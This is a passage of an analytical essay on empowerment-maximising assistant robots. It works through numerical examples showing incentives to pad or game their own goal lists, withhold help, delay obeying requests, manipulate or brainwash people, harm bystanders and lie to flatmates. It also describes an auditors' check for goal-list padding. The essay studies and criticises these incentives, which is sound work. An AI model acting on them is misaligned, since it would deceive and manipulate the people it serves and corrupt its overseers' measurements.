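A carpenter who adds forty colours of paint to the list distorts it on purpose, but goal sets can also go wrong when everyone means well. The list may split a goal into variants, leave out the person's real goal, or include goals that nobody cares about or that hurt somebody. Training may shape the list so that the robot seems to do better than it does. Even with a sensible list, the robot can have reasons to refuse people who want fewer options, or to change the person instead of the world.

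### Switches that nobody needs

In the switchboard example of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot that maximises empowerment gives a person seven working switches instead of opening four rooms, even though entering any of the rooms would attain a goal. With working switches, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable sequences of events, or 9 bits. With the rooms open and the switches frozen, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any step, or stay outside, which gives only 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. The robot would keep the rooms shut even if there were only two switches, because they allow 27 sequences. Yet someone with four possible goals can use at most 2 bits of this influence to pursue them, however many switches there are.

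A robot that counts attainable goals opens the rooms, but only if the switches stay off the list:

| Goals on the list | Attainable with rooms open | Attainable with switches working |
|---|---|---|
| The four rooms | 4 | 0 |
| The four rooms, and each switch being on | 4 | 7 |
| The four rooms, and every setting of the whole board | 5 | 64 |

In the last row, the person can reach 64 of the board's 128 settings with at most three flips. With open rooms, the person can reach five goals, the fifth being the setting the board already has. The counting robot then prefers the switchboard, which scores 6 bits, to the open rooms, which score 2.32 bits, much as the empowerment robot did.

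Such goals can easily get onto a list. If the switches control lamps, blinds and heating, a language model's list of what people want at home will include some switch positions, and some of those matter. The designer can instead limit the total weight of these goals. If all 128 settings share a total weight of 1, the switches can add at most 1 to the sum, however many there are, and the robot opens the rooms. The designer still has to recognise which goals belong together and choose a limit that suits the user, since a lighting technician, for example, would reasonably want a higher one.

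### When training shapes the list

Heitzig and Potham warn about convenient but inaccurate world models, and their warning extends to goal sets. They call the result "wishful thinking". The danger arises if the robot's score also guides the training of the component that supplies the goals.

Suppose the component adds twelve goals that hold whatever anyone does, such as "the house has a roof". With the kitchen open, the person can now attain 16 goals instead of four, so the score rises from 2 bits to 4, although the person can do nothing new. The workshop now gives 15 goals instead of three, so the robot distinguishes less sharply between the doors. At β_r = 5 it opens the kitchen 58 per cent of the time, down from 81 per cent.

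Padding the list of goals can raise this score because it is a plain sum, but deleting difficult goals would not, since unreachable goals contribute nothing. Deleting them would raise a weighted average, whose weights must sum to one, as in a compromise between counting goals and inferring them. With seven equal weights and the kitchen open, that average gives a score of log₂(4/7), or −0.81 bits. Moving all the weight to soup raises the score to 0.

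Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot that maximises power can game the choice of its own goal set. They announce a companion manuscript covering both this failure and an "architectural repair" for it, but it does not appear to be public yet.

The designer can prevent padding by fixing the list of goals before training and not letting the robot change it. But something must still determine which states count as "bread on the table". If that is a trained classifier, and the robot's score influences its training, it may eventually count a photograph of a loaf as bread. The designer therefore has to fix the classifier before the robot's training as well.

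A fixed list of goals also goes out of date. When a carpenter moves in, for example, somebody has to add goals to it. A robot that will evaluate itself by the updated list has a reason to influence what goes on it. The robot loses this reason if it evaluates all its plans, including those for next year, by the current list.

Auditors could also look for padding from outside. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that compares two numbers from records of people's behaviour. One is p, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is q, how often a goal picked at random from the list is attained anyway. They prove that, if people pursue all the goals equally often, an observer learns at least

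p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits about a person's goal from what happens. Suppose that the kitchen is open and that people who want something from the workshop give up. With the original seven goals, p is 4/7 and q is 4/49, which gives 1.13 bits. With the twelve extra goals, p rises to 16/19, but q rises to about 0.64, and the result falls to 0.14 bits. The padding has added 2 bits to the robot's score and removed most of the auditors'.

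To calculate p, the auditors must find out what people were pursuing, probably by asking them. They also need to check that p is greater than q, because the formula gives a positive number even when people attain their goals less often than they would by chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that this number should be used only to monitor a robot, never to train it, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt that measurement.

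### Goals that hurt somebody

If all goals have equal weight, "lock the flatmate in her room" counts as much as "make soup". Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot would seldom give people the means to harm others, because the harm would reduce the victim's power and the formula penalizes unequal power. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis.

At the middle setting for inequality, the robot divides one by the number of goals each person can attain and minimises the sum of these fractions. Suppose a person can attain four goals, and a key would let them attain a fifth, which harms the flatmate. The key would lower the person's fraction from 1/4 to 1/5, an improvement of 0.05. If the robot considers only the situation after it has decided about the key, it protects the flatmate by withholding the key only if the expected increase in the flatmate's fraction is at least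 0.05.

| What the flatmate would lose | Her attainable goals | The robot hands over the key if the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|
| The freedom to leave her room | from 4 to 1 | below 6.7% |
| The privacy of her diary | from 4 to 3 | below 60% |
| Half of a wide range of options | from 100 to 50 | anything, even 100% |

In the last row the harm adds only 0.01 to the total, so the robot hands over the key even if it is certain that the person will use it. The formula protects people with few options, but a victim may have many. The second row also assumes that a private diary is on the flatmate's list. If the designer forgot to include it, the robot would count no loss to her from reading the diary.

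The protection weakens further as more people benefit. At this setting, one person's loss of their last choice outweighs any gain to one other person with equally few options, but not always the combined gains to two. Suppose three people have two goals each, for a total of 1.5. If the robot can raise two of them to five goals each by reducing the third to one, it will do so, because the total falls to 1.4.

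The inequality parameter ξ (xi), which is 1 at the middling setting, must be at least log₂(k + 1) to rule this out for any gains to k others. That is 2 for three others and about 20 for a million. Heitzig and Potham defend their strong aversion to inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights. But at any fixed ξ, enough beneficiaries can outweigh one person's last choice, and most people don't think a right works that way.

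Deleting harmful goals from the robot's list can make it more dangerous if it also uses that list to forecast behaviour. Suppose the key that locks the flatmate in also opens a store cupboard. With both uses listed, the key takes the person from four goals to six, an improvement of 0.083. A uniform forecast gives a 1/6 chance that they lock the flatmate in, for an expected damage of 0.125, so the robot keeps the key. If the designer deletes the harmful goal, the improvement falls to 0.05, but the forecast chance of harm falls to zero, so the robot hands the key over. The designer can avoid this by deleting the goal from the list used for scoring and leaving it on the list used for forecasting. The robot then compares an improvement of 0.05 with an expected damage of 0.125 and keeps the key.

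People can also lose out when nobody wants to harm them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, an assistant learned to increase one user's empowerment in small gridworlds that the user shared with a bystander. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's paths. Whenever the user or the bystander reached a goal square, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced later states and compared this with the same measure under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

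The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. The bystander provably loses overall whenever the assistant's extra actions that help the user but harm the bystander do more harm than the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does.

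These results are a good reason to include bystanders in the robot's objective. They do not show whether Heitzig and Potham's formula would protect bystanders, because the assistant's objective covered only the user, the experiments measured influence instead of attainable goals, and the simulated people never adapted to the assistant. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to affect one another's power.

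### People who want fewer options, or one thing very much

Suppose someone who is trying to stop smoking wants the robot to lock up their cigarettes for a week. The robot's list of goals includes "smoke a cigarette", "go a week without smoking" and seven unrelated goals that the person is certain to be able to achieve. With the cigarettes within reach, the person can certainly smoke but has only a 20 per cent chance of lasting the week. With a reliability exponent of 2 and no discount, the sum is 7 + 1 + 0.2² = 8.04. With the cigarettes locked up, it is 7 + 0 + 1 = 8. The robot therefore slightly prefers to leave them out, and would do so if the person had any chance above zero of lasting the week with them within reach.

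Offering the lock as an option solves most of this problem. If the robot commits to locking up the cigarettes whenever the person asks, both goals are certain, and the sum is 9. The robot has to keep this commitment after the request, because unlocking the cupboard the next morning would raise the sum from 8 to 8.04. It also has to keep it when the person begs for a cigarette on the third day. Heitzig and Potham want their robot to allow for changes of mind, but here the person asked to be protected from changing their mind.

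The formula doesn't account for how much someone wants a goal. Suppose the car has enough petrol for one trip, and the robot can either drive the person to the hospital where their father is dying or fetch the ingredients for any of four dishes. Counting the goals each trip makes possible favours the shop by four to one. If the hospital trip were to fetch insulin instead, the robot would have another reason to make it, because falling ill would prevent the person from achieving many later goals. But seeing their father may not affect what they can do next week, so the robot may not have that additional reason to take them.

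Here too, the robot does best to commit to driving wherever the person asks, which makes all five goals attainable. That fails if it has to choose before it can reach the person. Heitzig and Potham see an advantage in limiting every capability to between 0 and 1, because this prevents domination by "utility monsters", people whose wants are so intense that they would claim everything. A designer could keep this protection and still allow for intensity by giving everyone 100 points to distribute. If the person had put 60 on seeing their father and 10 on each dish, the hospital would outscore the dishes by 60 to 40. But this requires asking people in advance and giving up equal weights.

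### Changing the person instead of the world

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that an AI can help people by empowering them, without knowing their particular goals or modelling their values in detail. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal requires similar means, such as knowledge, health and wealth. An AI that gives people those means would therefore help them whatever they ultimately want. Cannell adds that a powerful AI will need to model other agents anyway. A selfish AI would estimate its own future empowerment, and an altruistic one would apply much the same calculation to people.

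He also answers the worry that an AI will exploit any imperfect substitute for what people want. He argues that as the planning horizon grows, the best plans for most reasonable goals converge, and empowerment measures progress along the path they share. In his view, the values that depart furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change as humanity changes, so building them into an AI could be disastrous.

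One commenter replied that values such as fun and friendship are also the ones that determine what kind of future people get. People want them for their own sake, and would care a great deal if an AI treated them as optional.

Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that empowers people would aim for them to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving. He suggested giving the AI a discount rate closer to people's own and using learned human values for the short term, which is why his title says "almost".

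The counting robot has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a voucher buys any one of ten things. The person has ten attainable goals before the purchase and one afterwards. With a daily discount of 0.99 and a reliability exponent of 2, a choice d days away counts as 10 × 0.99^(2d) goals, which stays above 1 for 114 days. A robot that could commit to a delivery date, and that gave equal weight to every day over a long period, would therefore deliver the voucher almost four months late. With a discount of 0.9, it would wait ten days. Heitzig and Potham note that delay preserves people's power to decide, but that the robot must eventually obey because otherwise the goal would be unattainable. This requirement does not prevent a long delay.

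The commenter's hardest question was about changing people. Suppose an AI could either spend Monday gathering resources to give someone on Tuesday, or spend Monday brainwashing that person to be hungrier for power, so that they gather more resources from Tuesday onwards. The first plan is good and the second is bad, but both raise the person's future empowerment, and the commenter could not see how the formula would give them different scores.

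Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans could produce wealth for people more effectively than it could brainwash them into producing it. This argument depends on how much effort each option takes, so it fails wherever persuasion is easy. In his own essay, Cannell describes using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit". He also predicts that an AI would eventually try to change some aspects of human minds, and argues that this would probably be in people's long-term interest. Someone who values the traits that the AI would remove has no reason to accept that argument.

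Heitzig and Potham's robot has less reason to change what people want. Its score does not depend on anyone's actual goal, so making a person crave soup adds nothing to it directly. But the score does depend on how effectively people pursue their goals. Suppose a person visits a neighbour out of habit one evening in five, whatever they had planned. Their capability for each of the kitchen's four dishes is then 0.8, which gives them 1.36 bits of power. Breaking the habit would raise this to 2 bits, so the robot has an incentive to break it. Adding "visit the neighbour" to the list of goals does not remove the incentive, because power would still rise by 0.49 bits, to its maximum, if the person visited only when that was the evening's goal.

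A person's score also rises when they choose more carefully. With the six-option menu from earlier, raising a person's reliability β from 2 to 4 increases their power from 1.09 bits to 2.33. Heitzig and Potham note that if β varies with the situation, the robot has an incentive to create situations that raise β. The robot could do that by letting the person sleep or giving them stimulants.

A designer could remove these incentives by calculating every capability from the person's present habits and skills. But the robot would then also gain nothing from teaching useful skills, which Heitzig and Potham hope their robot would do. Without this change, teaching someone who burns nine loaves in ten to burn only one in ten would raise bread's contribution from 0.01 to 0.81. The designer could instead count only the improvements that people ask for, but the robot might then persuade them to ask.

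Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might also deceive people about one another. Suppose each of two flatmates will clean the kitchen only if they believe the other cleans it more often. They cannot both be right, but if both believe it, the kitchen stays clean and both can cook. The robot would therefore have a reason to lie to at least one of them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. The robot would still lie if the penalty were smaller than the gain from a clean kitchen.
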